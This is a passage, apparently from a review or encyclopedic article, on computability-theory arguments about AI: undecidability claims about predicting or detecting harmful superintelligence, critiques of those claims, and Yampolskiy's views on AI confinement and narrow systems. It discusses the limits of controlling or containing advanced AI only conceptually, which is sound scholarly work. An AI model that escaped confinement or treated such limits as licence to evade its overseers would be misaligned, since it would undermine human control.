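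Other writers still apply computability theory to AI, though not always to argue that it is dangerous. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's work on the limits of proof that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. A 2023 mailing-list post, *Runaway AI not likely*, uses the same kind of theorem to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, on the grounds that if nobody can tell from a program's code what it will do, an AI trying to improve itself can't verify that its next version will be better. The two arguments have the same weakness, because an AI doesn't need a method for judging every possible successor, just as keepers don't need one for judging every possible AI.

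*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) challenges another claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. They based this on Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as intelligence. Harm also depends on more than the function a program computes, since a recipe that can be dangerous in a chemist's hands is harmless in an empty room. This objection doesn't affect the proof about HaltHarm, which uses the halting problem directly.

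Yampolskiy's practical advice has changed more than his view of confinement. In 2012 he already considered confinement temporary, and he rejected a ban on AI research as unenforceable. In 2022 he wrote that people should consider limited moratoriums and even partial bans on some kinds of AI. He also recommended investigating collections of powerful but narrow AI systems, much like Drexler's specialists, because each would be easier to control than a single general one.
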